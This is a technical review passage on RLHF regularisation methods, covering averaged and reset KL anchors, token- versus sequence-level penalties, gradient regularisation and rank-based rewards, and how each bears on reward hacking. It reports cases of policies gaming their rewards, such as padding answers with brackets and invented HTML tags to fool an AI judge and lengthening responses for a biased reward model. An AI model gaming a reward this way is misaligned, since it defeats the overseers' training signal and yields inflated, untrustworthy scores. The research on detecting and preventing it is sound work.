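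By this calculation, moving the anchor is equivalent to lowering β. But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resets beat even a penalty that weakens during training, so the path the policy takes seems to matter as well as the optimum it is moving towards. The paper's explanation is that resets lead to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights reduce reward only slightly and the reward model judges the policy's responses more accurately. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, and the theory leaves open whether a policy can settle in a region that is flat but wrong.

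### The fading tie to the initial model

The initial model is a useful anchor because the reward model is most reliable near it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can hack their reward model when it moves further away. An averaged anchor gives up this protection early. At the update rate of 0.01 in their general setup, the initial weights fall below 1% of the average within about 500 of 9,000 steps. At the rate of 0.1 reported for their comparison of anchors, this takes only 44 steps. The word "gradual" therefore describes the policy's movement away from the initial model better than the anchor's loss of the initial weights, which is almost immediate.

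WARP makes up for this after training. Its last stage moves the merged policy back along a straight line towards its starting point, keeping 30% of the distance by default. In the worked example, that would leave the policy about 1,360 units from its starting point, still well beyond the 100 units with a fixed anchor. This stage also comes too late to affect which responses the policy explored and learned from.

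### Keeping two anchors

Another reply is to keep both anchors during training. The fullest treatment comes from He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They penalise

β[w·KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − w)·KL(π ‖ π_t)],

where π_0 is the initial model, π_t is the current policy before the update, and w (their α) divides the penalty between them. Adding the two logarithms shows that this equals a penalty with a single anchor proportional to π_0^w · π_t^(1−w), apart from a constant that does not depend on π. The anchor is an average again, but of log-probabilities instead of weights, and the initial model's share never fades.

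This changes where training ends. Each round gives π_(t+1) ∝ π_0^w · π_t^(1−w) · exp(r/β). If the rounds converge, π_(t+1) and π_t are the same, and solving for them gives

π ∝ π_0 · exp(r/(wβ)).

That is the optimum for a fixed anchor with strength wβ. The fixed anchor determines where the policy ends up, and the recent anchor affects only the path it takes and how fast it moves. In the worked example, the policy would stop at 1,000 units with w = 0.1 but would never stop with w = 0.

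The results from He and colleagues are consistent with this at the extreme. As they lowered w, scores rose and responses grew longer. At w = 0, responses were needlessly long and 8% of them lacked the token that marks the end, which He and colleagues call reward hacking. These are plausible symptoms of reward hacking, though they did not report a gold reward falling while the proxy rose.

The benefits are harder to judge. On a helpfulness task, ordinary PPO beat the initial model in 80.9% of comparisons. Adding both penalties raised this to 88.4%, and adding clipping as well raised it to 90.4%. But the judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which also supplied the rewards in the paper's main experiments with the same base model, so it may not be an independent measure of quality. The paper's final method, which replaces the policy gradient with weighted supervised fine-tuning, also did well when GPT-4-Turbo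 was the judge. However, a policy-gradient version with the same two penalties collapsed during training, which suggests that much of the stability came from the fine-tuning.

Their plots of reward against KL cannot show that the method achieves more reward for the same drift from the initial model, because the horizontal axis for their own method shows the blended KL rather than that drift. With w = 0.1, a policy 50 nats from the initial model and very close to π_t would appear at about 5 nats.

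In *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026) observe that a penalty towards the previous policy controls how fast the policy moves but not how far, because small steps can add up without limit. Their method, SAGE-GRPO, adds a second anchor for "position control", a copy of the policy that they refresh every N steps.

However, that anchor moves too. With the worked numbers, an anchor refreshed every 100 steps would let the policy travel about 5,700 units in 9,000 steps, and one refreshed every 1,000 steps would let it travel 900. Refreshing the anchor less often slows the drift, but only a fixed anchor can stop it. SAGE-GRPO's automatic adjustment weakens this control further, because it lowers the penalty when the KL is well above its target and raises it when the KL is well below. Ziegler and colleagues did the opposite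 to hold the KL steady.

The results depend on how Zheng and colleagues weighted the three parts of the reward, which were visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. With equal weights, the two moving anchors reached an overall score of 0.22, the same as a fixed anchor and below the 0.49 of a run with no penalty. With more weight on agreement with the prompt, they reached 0.81, against 0.29 for the fixed anchor and −0.12 without a penalty. All these scores come from the model that supplied the training reward. In a separate study, 29 people preferred SAGE-GRPO's videos to those of three other methods, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the anchors.

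### Penalising whole responses or single tokens

The KL penalty applies to the whole response in WARP, but to each token in GRPO and Zhang and Ba's method, so two runs with the same anchor and β can behave differently.

Let ρ_n be the log-ratio between policy and anchor at token n, given all the text before it, and let ω_n be the gradient of the policy's log-probability for that token. The average gradients of the two penalties are then

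whole response: E[Σ_n (ρ_n + ρ_(n+1) + … + ρ_L) ω_n]

single tokens: E[Σ_n ρ_n ω_n],

where L is the last token. The log-ratios of earlier tokens drop out of the first expression because ω_n averages to zero once the preceding text is given. Both penalties have the same average value. They differ in what they hold responsible for it, since the sequence-level penalty charges each token for all the divergence that follows.

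For example, a policy's first token might begin either a short answer or a long derivation, and the policy may have moved far from the anchor only in how it writes derivations. The sequence-level penalty makes the policy less likely to start a derivation. The token-level penalty does not affect that choice, but pulls the probabilities of each later token back towards the anchor's. Only the sequence-level penalty follows the true gradient of the penalised objective, so the exact optimum π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z applies only to that version.

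The drawback of the sequence-level penalty is that it is noisy. When two policies are close, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL. If the KL over a whole response is 0.02 nats, the log-ratio averages 0.02 but has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The penalty applies nearly all of that noise to every early token.

The benefit of including later tokens' log-ratios in the sequence-level penalty depends on how closely the anchor follows the policy. The average log-ratio of a later token is the KL at that token, which shrinks with the square of the lag, while the pull from a token's own log-ratio shrinks only in proportion to the lag. When the anchor follows closely, the two penalties therefore push in nearly the same direction on average, so the lag equation describes both, and the sequence-level penalty mainly adds noise. When the anchor is fixed and distant, the later terms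 can be large and informative.

Zhang and Ba prefer the token-level penalty for reasoning and search tasks, where responses are long and rewards reliable. When they trained a model to answer questions with a search engine, accuracy was 10.6% for WARP, 31.2% for GRPO with a fixed anchor, and 34.8% for GRPO with an averaged anchor and a token-level penalty. WARP's published recipe also uses a different policy-gradient method from GRPO and merges separate runs, so the form of the penalty may explain only part of the gap. If a learned reward model overrates certain kinds of response, discouraging the policy from starting them could justify some added noise, but these experiments do not test that because their answers can be checked.

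## Does averaging the policy reduce reward hacking in practice?

Since 2023, researchers have tested averaged policies mainly as reset points and as KL anchors. Training with an average usually reaches a higher reward than ordinary training for the same drift. It is much less clear whether it also reduces reward hacking, because most experiments scored the finished policy with the same reward model that had trained it. Researchers have used a gold reward to test a closely related method, which resets the anchor to a copy of the current policy, and the results are encouraging but uneven.

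### What reward and drift can show

Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted reward against drift over the whole training run to see which method drifted least at each level of reward. They argued against comparing methods after a fixed number of training steps. That number is arbitrary, because developers stop a run before drift becomes catastrophic, and a method that learns quickly can look worse on drift because it has learned more by that point. Ramé and colleagues used the same kind of plot to judge WARP.

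The reward–drift plot distinguishes better training from slower training, but it uses the proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues added an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy score at a given KL rose but the gold score did not. Their penalty would have looked like an improvement on such a plot. A better curve can therefore reflect either more or less reward hacking at a given KL.

Low KL does not rule out hacking either. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, and a policy behaves as if it sampled 16 answers from the initial model and kept the longest. Its KL divergence from the initial model is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, compared with tens of nats for WARP's policies.

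### Resetting the policy to its average

Elastic Reset periodically sets the policy back to its average, and the average back to the initial model. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested it on three tasks of increasing size.

The smallest experiment is a translation game. One network translates French captions into English, a second translates the English into German, and the training signal depends only on the German. The signal doesn't require the English to be readable, so it can turn into a code that only the second network can decode. The researchers had correct English translations for some of the French, so they could directly measure how much the English degraded. The table gives final scores in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations (higher is better).

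| Method | German (rewarded) | English (not rewarded) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| REINFORCE with extra supervised training on English | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Resets to the initial model | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Resets to the average | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 33.0 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the improvement in German and ended with English as good as at the start. Of the three tasks, this one comes closest to testing for reward hacking, because training did not optimise the English score, which measures what the first network was supposed to do. But the German translator, which supplies the reward, keeps learning from correct translations throughout the run, whereas the reward model in RLHF usually stays fixed, so its errors persist.

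In the table, resetting to the average also did better than resetting to the initial model, and returning the average to the initial model added almost nothing. If the average had mostly consisted of the initial weights, the two resets should have given similar results. The results fit better with an average that stayed close to the current policy and removed noise from it. The choice of η also mattered little, although values from 0.95 to 0.999 correspond to average ages of 19 to 999 updates.

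The second task is closer to RLHF. GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, completes film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewards positive ones. Drift is measured by the policy's perplexity on real reviews, which started at 32.45. PPO ended with a sentiment score of 0.596 and a perplexity of 33.45, while Elastic Reset ended with 0.611 and 33.32. Both differences are within the reported error. The difference is clearer in the curves over the whole run, where Elastic Reset drifted less at every level of reward. The two methods used different KL coefficients (0.1 for PPO and 0.001 for Elastic Reset), but Elastic Reset matched the best PPO runs with a KL penalty even when it had no penalty itself.

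Here each part of the reset did seem to matter. Resetting only to the average worked better at low reward, resetting to the initial model worked better at high reward, and Elastic Reset beat both. This is puzzling because the starting weights fade from the average long before the next reset, about 22,000 updates later. Returning the average to the initial model should therefore make no difference, and the gap between Elastic Reset and resetting only to the average may be noise.

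Perplexity on real reviews is also a weak detector of hacking. Suppose a policy produced useless, high-scoring text half the time and otherwise behaved like the initial model. Every real review would then be half as probable. For reviews of 50 tokens, this would raise the perplexity by a factor of 2^(1/50), from 32.45 to only 32.9, which is a smaller increase than ordinary PPO caused.

In the largest task, Meta's LLaMA-7B answers technical questions from Stack Exchange. The reward model predicts which of two answers received more upvotes and is right 64% of the time. After 600 epochs, PPO had raised the reward by 0.81 and Elastic Reset by 0.96. These figures are averages over three reward models trained with different random seeds, only one of which was used to train LLaMA-7B. Averaging can expose errors specific to one reward model, but it is a modest check on hacking because all three were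 trained on the same upvotes and probably share their main biases.

The researchers also ran the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to see whether training had damaged a related skill. The initial model solved 11.0% of the problems at the first attempt. PPO lowered this to 7.8%, while Elastic Reset left it at 11.0%. With ten attempts, the initial model solved 12.7%, the PPO model 10.7% and the Elastic Reset model 13.0%.

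This is good evidence that the method reduced forgetting in that run, though the first-attempt gap is only about five of the benchmark's 164 problems. The comparison also covers only the final models. Elastic Reset's last reset came 80 epochs before the end, and an earlier PPO checkpoint with a similar reward might have kept more of its programming ability. The result is weak evidence about hacking, because a policy can keep its programming ability and still exploit the reward model on other questions. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that they measured performance with the reward model they had optimised, and that a gold reward model would have been better.

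### How much of the benefit comes from averaging?

Noukhovitch and colleagues used the film reviews again to test averaging without resets. They ran PPO for 100 epochs with a weaker penalty and tracked an average of the policy's weights without using it in training. The averaged policy drifted less than the current policy at the same sentiment score. But it improved slowly, and its reward did not rise even slightly until the current policy was near the maximum reward. Averaging smoothed the training, but resets were needed to reach a high reward with little drift.

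The critic may account for some of the improvement. Elastic Reset keeps the critic when it resets the policy, so each new round begins with better predictions of reward. PPO with a critic that never learned reached the same reward with more drift. The critic cannot explain all of the improvement, because Elastic Reset also helped in the translation game, which had no critic. Any part it does explain would not carry over to GRPO, which has no critic either.

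Ramé and colleagues also evaluated averages that took no part in training. For every fixed-anchor run, the averaged weights gave at least as much reward at a given KL as the policy itself. The researchers think this partly explains why an average makes a good anchor, since the penalty then pulls the policy towards a slightly better one. A cruder average of four checkpoints from steps 6,000 to 9,000 of a single run gave no improvement, probably because the checkpoints were so similar.

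### The averaged anchor in WARP

WARP has three stages, and the paper's main results come from all three combined. The first trains several policies, each with an average of its own weights as the anchor. The second merges the policies, and the third moves the merged policy part of the way back to its starting point. The cycle can then repeat from the resulting policy.

Ramé and colleagues tested the first stage alone by training Google's Gemma 7B with REINFORCE. They compared an averaged anchor at β = 0.1 with the fixed SFT anchor at several values of β. Close to the initial model, a fixed anchor with β = 0.01 gave the same reward for the same KL. The averaged anchor gave higher reward only further from the initial model, where its reward was still rising after the fixed-anchor runs had levelled off. A penalty that limits how fast the policy moves rather than how far should produce this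 result. However, Ramé and colleagues expect their reward model to be least accurate in this region, and they had no stronger model to check it against because they had used the largest one available to them for training.

The passage comparing the anchors gives an update rate of 0.1, probably a misprint, because an appendix states that every run with an averaged anchor used 0.01. It also reports that lowering the update rate to 0.005 had much the same effect as strengthening the penalty to β = 0.2. Each change gave a marginally better curve and slower training. The lag equation predicts this similarity. In strongly curved directions, the policy's speed is proportional to the update rate (1 − η) divided by β, so either change halves it.

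### What merging adds

The policies that WARP merges differ only in the order of their training prompts, yet their weights moved in almost perpendicular directions from the common start. The plain average of two perpendicular moves of length l has length l/√2, or about 0.71l, so it lies closer to the initial model and has a lower KL. WARP instead uses spherical interpolation, which here stretches the plain average back to length l. Ramé and colleagues found that the plain average mainly lowered the KL, whereas spherical interpolation raised the reward and slightly raised the KL.

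They also compared the policies' answers with those of three models from Mistral. An answer judged slightly better, better or much better than its rival scored 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points, and worse answers lost the same amounts.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, an earlier release | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Averaged anchor, no merging | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
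| WARP, one cycle | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three cycles | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five cycles | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

These comparisons depend less on the training reward than any other result in the paper, but they give little evidence that the averaged anchor helps. The policy trained with the averaged anchor alone only equalled the earlier Gemma release, and the improvement came with merging. The comparisons include no policy trained with a fixed anchor in the same experiment, so they cannot show which anchor produced better answers.

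The later cycles look like mild over-optimisation. The reward rose by less with each cycle, while the side-by-side scores stopped improving after the third. Ramé and colleagues also found that responses grew longer as KL increased and that, at the same KL, they were longer in the third cycle than in the first. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, because reward models often score longer answers higher.

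Merging improved the reward–drift curve but worsened length bias, a known kind of reward hacking. Merging can cancel the quirks of a single run, but all the policies train against the same reward model and can learn the same exploits. Ramé and colleagues countered the length bias by subtracting 0.0005 from the reward for each unit of length. Merging a policy trained with this deduction and one trained without it gave shorter responses and a better reward–drift curve.

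### Moving the reference in direct preference optimisation

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that have no reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a fixed dataset. Let m be the policy's log-odds for the preferred response over the rejected one, log[π(preferred)/π(rejected)], and let m_ref be the same quantity for the anchor, which DPO papers call the reference policy. For each pair, DPO minimises

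−log σ(β(m − m_ref)).

The pair's influence on the weights is proportional to σ(−β(m − m_ref)). This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy separates the two responses more widely than the reference does. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.05 when m exceeds m_ref by 30 nats.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference follow the policy. They wanted to address a common failure of DPO, in which the preferred and rejected responses both become less probable and the freed probability goes to responses outside the dataset. They argue that training can hardly reverse this decline once a pair's influence has faded. Copying the policy into the reference makes m equal to m_ref and restores the pair's influence to 0.5.

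Their method, TR-DPO (trust region DPO), has two versions. A soft update moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's after every step, forming an exponential moving average. A hard update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. In tests with Pythia 2.8B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, soft updates that moved the reference 50–60% of the way worked particularly well, as did hard updates every 512 steps. The soft average trails the policy by no more than one update, whereas the copied reference is on average about 256 steps old. Both versions keep the pairs' influence from fading, which may matter more than how smoothly the reference moves.

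GPT-4 judged the results in place of people. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, moving the reference improved win rates by 8.4% for DPO and by about 15% for two related methods, IPO and KTO. With Llama 3, the gains on general benchmarks were 9.5 points for DPO, 15.1 for IPO and 2.3 for KTO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also had GPT-4 score answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. At equal KL from the SFT model, policies with a moving reference scored higher. This is stronger evidence than a reward–drift curve, because the score did not come from the training objective. However, it concerns a different failure from exploiting a reward model's errors, since DPO never uses a reward model to score new responses during training.

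### Training on answers that can be checked

WARP was a 2024 method for conversation, and later work has applied the averaged anchor to reasoning and tool use. In their search experiment, Zhang and Ba trained Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on seven sets of questions. The model scored 34.8% on average with the averaged anchor and 31.2% with GRPO's fixed anchor. The averaged anchor did better on all seven sets, by 0.3 to 6.6 points.

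A better estimate of the KL divergence raised accuracy more than averaging did. GRPO normally estimates the divergence at each position from the single token that the policy sampled. Zhang and Ba calculate the exact contribution of the most probable tokens (32 in their main tests) and sample one more token to represent the rest. With the averaged anchor, this raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. Averaging therefore accounted for about a third of the total improvement over GRPO. The averaged anchor also beat a fixed anchor when both used the better estimate.

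That result is for the forward KL, which averages over the anchor's tokens instead of the policy's. GRPO's usual estimate has the same gradient on average, so the comparison is fair. With the more common reverse KL, accuracy reached only 36.4%. Adding a term that shifted probability towards less likely tokens raised it to 42.5%.

Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and report that the averaged anchor outperformed GRPO on all six benchmarks, raising the mean from 50.3% to 52.8%. Accuracy over 16 attempts also rose, which suggests the policy had not simply become more certain of a few solutions. They found that training without a KL penalty tended to collapse when they updated all the weights.

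WARP scored 10.6% on the search questions, not far above the untrained model's 5.9%. Because the policy had learned so little, it is weak evidence of how WARP performs on the conversations Ramé and colleagues designed it for.

These experiments are good evidence that an averaged anchor can make training more stable and effective. They cannot show that it prevents a policy from hacking a learned reward model, because the reward came from comparing answers with known solutions. A policy can do little to raise this kind of reward except answer correctly, so an anchor that lets it move further is mostly an advantage.

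### Resetting the anchor, measured by a gold reward

Noukhovitch later co-wrote *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, which uses a gold reward, which Elastic Reset lacked. The later paper's resets happen after a set number of steps and change only the anchor, not the policy.

The design follows Gao and colleagues. The task is summarising Reddit posts, and the gold reward model has 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the gold model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary.

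| Model | SFT only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, anchor resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Anchor resets improved GRPO by about 16 points for two of the models and 8 for a third, and made almost no difference for the fourth. For Pythia 1B, the researchers also plotted the gold score against the KL from the initial model, and no strength of the ordinary penalty matched the resets. This comparison avoids the weakness of the reward–drift curves because training had not optimised the gold score.

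TR-DPO did not repeat its earlier success. It was slightly worse than DPO for both Pythia models and slightly better for both Qwen models. The researchers suggest that resets help GRPO by steering it away from sharp peaks in the reward model's scores. DPO has no reward model, so it cannot have this problem. If they are right, TR-DPO's gains with GPT-4 as judge had some other cause, and neither result is much evidence for or against the other.

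A second experiment was less favourable to resets. It used general instructions from AlpacaFarm, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, both labelled the preferences and judged the results. Resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons for Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while a fixed anchor won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. These runs lasted only 500 or 1,000 steps, and the researchers picked the checkpoint from each run with the highest win rate on training prompts. Choosing when to stop already limits over-optimisation, so the resets may have had less to improve.

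### Would an averaged anchor do the same?

These results may not support averaged anchors, even though both kinds of anchor follow the policy, because the researchers' measurements suggest that timing matters. After each reset, the gradient became large and the reward climbed quickly. The gradient shrank only once the reward had levelled off. The policy then became less sensitive to small random changes in its weights, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The researchers found it important to keep training after the reward stagnated.

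An anchor that stays still between resets gives the policy time to settle in this way. An averaged anchor moves after every update, so neither the policy nor the anchor settles as long as the reward favours further change. If the benefit comes from settling, an averaged anchor might miss much of it. Comparing fixed, reset and averaged anchors under the same gold reward would show whether it does, but this paper did not test an averaged anchor.

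### Gradient regularisation

If flat regions of the reward protect the policy, training can aim for them directly. Gradient regularisation does this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward gradient, ‖∇J‖², from the objective. To estimate how the penalty should change the weights, the method computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again with the same responses, and divides the difference between the two gradients by the step size. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

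The argument for flatness is that a reward model's scores should not change abruptly when the response barely changes. Suppose two similar responses have true rewards that differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model scores them at least 2 points apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the higher-scoring response at most 62% of the time, but the reward model predicts at least 88%. Each such pair therefore adds at least 2(0.88 − 0.62)² ≈ 0.13 nats to the reward model's loss. A policy that produces fewer of these pairs produces responses that the reward model scores more accurately.

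On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation without a KL penalty won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons at the three model sizes, more than either anchor at each size. The researchers then repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with new reward models. Gradient regularisation had the largest advantage when the reward model was weak, but anchor resets were slightly better with the most accurate reward model, where there was less to exploit.

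The clearest case of reward hacking in the paper involves an AI judge. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems, and another model of the same size scored its answers with the correct solution in view. The policy answered 37.5% of the test problems correctly before training, but only 1.9% after training with no regularisation. In runs with a smaller model, the policy filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags that misled the judge, whose scores rose sharply. A penalty for moving away from the fixed initial model prevented the collapse and brought accuracy to 55.5%. With gradient regularisation instead, accuracy reached 67.8%.

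The fixed anchor was less useful when a simple rule checked the answers, and it lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. Holding the policy near its starting point helped greatly when the reward was unreliable but hurt performance when the reward was reliable. The experiments with the AI judge did not include a moving anchor, but there is reason to doubt that one would have offered the same protection. Once the policy regularly wrote the brackets and tags, an anchor that followed it would have made them probable too, so the penalty on them would have shrunk.

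## How are reward scores turned into ranks, and why?

Rank-based methods change the rewards themselves, whereas a moving anchor changes only how far the policy moves to increase them. These methods keep the reward model's ordering of the responses but discard the distances between their scores. Group rank is a response's place among the responses that the current policy has just written for the same prompt, so the comparison changes as the policy does. The reference quantile is instead the share of a fixed policy's responses to that prompt that score lower than the response.

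### Rank within the group

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO* (group ordinal policy optimization), change only the advantage in GRPO. They sort the G responses in a group by reward, which gives each one a rank ρ, from 1 for the best to G for the worst. The advantage is

A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1).

The best response always gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The limits of ±2 correspond to two standard deviations of a z-score. In a group of eight, each step is 4/7, or about 0.57, and the advantages have a root-mean-square size of 1.31, compared with 1 for z-scores. At the same β, the KL penalty is therefore weaker relative to the reward.

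A response's rank depends on which other responses are in its group. Let u be the probability that a new response from the current policy scores lower than a given response. In a group of G, an average of (G − 1)(1 − u) of the others score higher, so the expected advantage is 4u − 2 for any group size. Group rank is therefore a noisy measurement of the response's quantile under the current policy. For a median response in a group of eight, the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.76, which is more than the gap in advantage between adjacent ranks.

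### Quantile under a fixed reference policy

The reference quantile of a response y to a prompt x is

q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) < r(x, y)) + ½ P(r(x, y′) = r(x, y)),

where y′ is a response from the reference policy, usually the SFT model. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, call it the calibrated reward and estimate it as follows:

1. Before training, the reference policy writes K responses to each training prompt.
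2. The reward model scores them, and the developer stores the scores.
3. During training, the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it.
4. The share of stored scores below the new score, plus half the share equal to it, replaces the new score as the reward.

They used K = 100. With probability 1 − δ, the largest error for any response to a given prompt is at most √(log(2/δ)/(2K)), which is 0.14 for K = 100 and δ = 0.05. The typical error for a response near the middle of the ranking is about 0.05. Because the stored scores don't change, the error is the same every time training returns to that prompt, whereas the noise in a group rank is new each time.

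Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, stored only 1 to 20 scores per prompt and fitted the policy to a fixed dataset by regression. When the training responses came from the reference policy, storing more scores improved the results. When they came from a stronger model, one to three scores were enough, because most of the training responses scored above nearly everything the reference policy wrote. The estimated rank is too coarse to separate responses that score this high. With 100 stored responses, a response at the true 99th percentile beats all of them 37% of the time and earns the maximum reward of 1, the same as any better response.

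The average reference quantile of a policy's responses is its win rate against the reference policy, according to the reward model's scores. It starts at 0.5 and can rise towards 1, but the average group rank is the same in every group, however good the policy becomes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about win rates within a group, which add up to a constant for any policy. If the policy improves until its median response matches the reference policy's 90th percentile, that response has a reference quantile of 0.9 but an expected group-rank advantage of 0.

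The optimiser can use group rank directly as an advantage, but the reference quantile is a reward from which it must still compute one. Standard GRPO does this by z-scoring the quantiles.

### A group with one outlier

Suppose the reward model gives eight responses scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 9.0. The scores have a mean of 2.26 and a standard deviation of 2.55. The table shows the advantages under three treatments.

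| Reward | Mean subtracted | z-score | Group rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +6.74 | +2.64 | +2.00 |
| 1.6 | −0.66 | −0.26 | +1.43 |
| 1.5 | −0.76 | −0.30 | +0.86 |
| 1.4 | −0.86 | −0.34 | +0.29 |
| 1.3 | −0.96 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| 1.2 | −1.06 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| 1.1 | −1.16 | −0.46 | −1.43 |
| 1.0 | −1.26 | −0.49 | −2.00 |

Under z-scores, the outlier is the only response that training makes more likely. The second-best response gets a negative advantage, close to that of the worst. Using ranks restores the distinctions among the other seven responses and gives the second-best an advantage of +1.43.

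The outlier still has the largest advantage, but ranking reduces it from 2.64 to 2.00. The reduction is modest because z-scores are limited too. In a group of G responses, no z-score can exceed √(G − 1). For eight responses the limit is 2.65, so even a reward of 900 would hardly have raised the outlier's advantage. In a group of 64 the limit is 7.9, and ranking changes the outlier's own advantage more.

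A large update toward the response that scored 9.0 is useful if the answer is excellent. But if the response earned that score by exploiting an error in the reward model, it still receives the highest reward after ranking.

### A group with almost no differences

Now suppose the scores are 1.500, 1.501 and so on up to 1.507. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one 50.2% of the time, so the reward model rates all the responses as practically equal.

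Subtracting the mean gives the best response an advantage of +0.0035 and the worst −0.0035, so the group barely affects the policy. Z-scores turn these into +1.53 and −1.53, and ranks turn them into +2 and −2. Ranks therefore slightly worsen GRPO's tendency to magnify trivial differences. Subtracting the mean alone has the opposite weakness, since the outlier in the previous example then affects the policy about 1,900 times as strongly as the best response here.

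These responses get nearly equal reference quantiles, because their scores are compared with a wider range of scores. If the reference policy's scores had a standard deviation of 1 and a mean near 1.5, all eight quantiles would lie within 0.3 percentage points of one another. Z-scoring the exact quantiles would magnify the differences again. But if the quantiles were estimated from only 100 stored scores, the eight estimates would usually be identical and the group would have no effect.

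In groups of two, z-scores and ranks differ only in scale. Gao, Shi and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so the z-scores are always +1 and −1, and the ranks are +2 and −2.

### Ties and coarse scores

Choi and colleagues' formula gives each response its own rank and does not cover ties. If a program sorts the scores, eight responses with the same score get advantages from +2 to −2, according to their order in the list. That order is unrelated to quality, so the effects of these advantages cancel on average, but each one adds noise. Z-scores give all eight responses an advantage of zero.

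Averaging the tied ranks solves this. Eight tied responses share rank 4.5, which the formula converts to zero. If an automatic check marks three of eight answers as correct, the correct ones share rank 2 and get +1.43, and the wrong ones share rank 6 and get −0.86. The z-scores, +1.29 and −0.77, are slightly smaller but have the same ratio, as they always do when there are only two possible scores. Sorting without averaging ties would give one of the wrong answers a positive advantage of 0.29.

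For reference quantiles, how ties are counted affects how much each prompt matters. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, while Matrenok and colleagues count it as a full win. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem with probability p and the score is 1 or 0. A correct answer then earns 0.5 more than a wrong one if ties count as half, but p more if they count in full. If they count in full, a problem the reference policy solves 90% of the time matters nine times as much as one it solves 10% of the time. The two rules agree for continuous scores, where ties are rare. Matrenok and colleagues work out a separate version of their method for scores with few possible values.

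AI judges often give whole-number scores, so ties are common. The judges can also be inconsistent. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, had a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts from 1 to 10, and repeated every judgement 16 times. They found a median agreement of 0.614 among the 16 resulting orders, where 1 is perfect agreement, and suggest that stable training needs at least 0.9. Some of the disagreement may come from responses of nearly equal quality, but the result shows that ranking responses does not by itself make the judgements reliable.

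Patel and colleagues worry that one mistaken score shifts the mean and standard deviation, and therefore every advantage in the group. Instead of ranking, they treat a score as a series of tests of whether the response reached at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. They compute a separate advantage for each test and add them up. Normalising by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a test that only one response passes. For scores of 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 10, ordinary z-scores put the 10 four times as far above the 6s as the 6s are above the 5s. The unweighted sum of tests raises that ratio to six. One of their weighting schemes, which favours tests that about half the responses pass, lowers it to 3.5. Protection against a single inflated score therefore depends more on the weights than on the division into tests.

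### What ranks preserve and what they lose

Choi and colleagues argue that an optimiser should use the information that a reward model learns best. Reward models learn from comparisons, so their scores should show which response is preferable more reliably than they show by how much.

Ranks depend only on the order of the scores, so no strictly increasing transformation changes them. If every score r in the outlier group were replaced with eʳ, the top score would become about 8,100 and the others would lie between 2.7 and 5.0. The z-scores of the other seven would all become −0.38, erasing the differences between them, but the group ranks would stay the same. Balashankar and colleagues prove that reference quantiles have the same property. They also plotted the scores of 100 responses against their ranks for each of ten prompts. The relation varied from prompt to prompt, so a given gap in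 score did not have a consistent meaning, which is a practical reason to want a measure that such transformations don't change.

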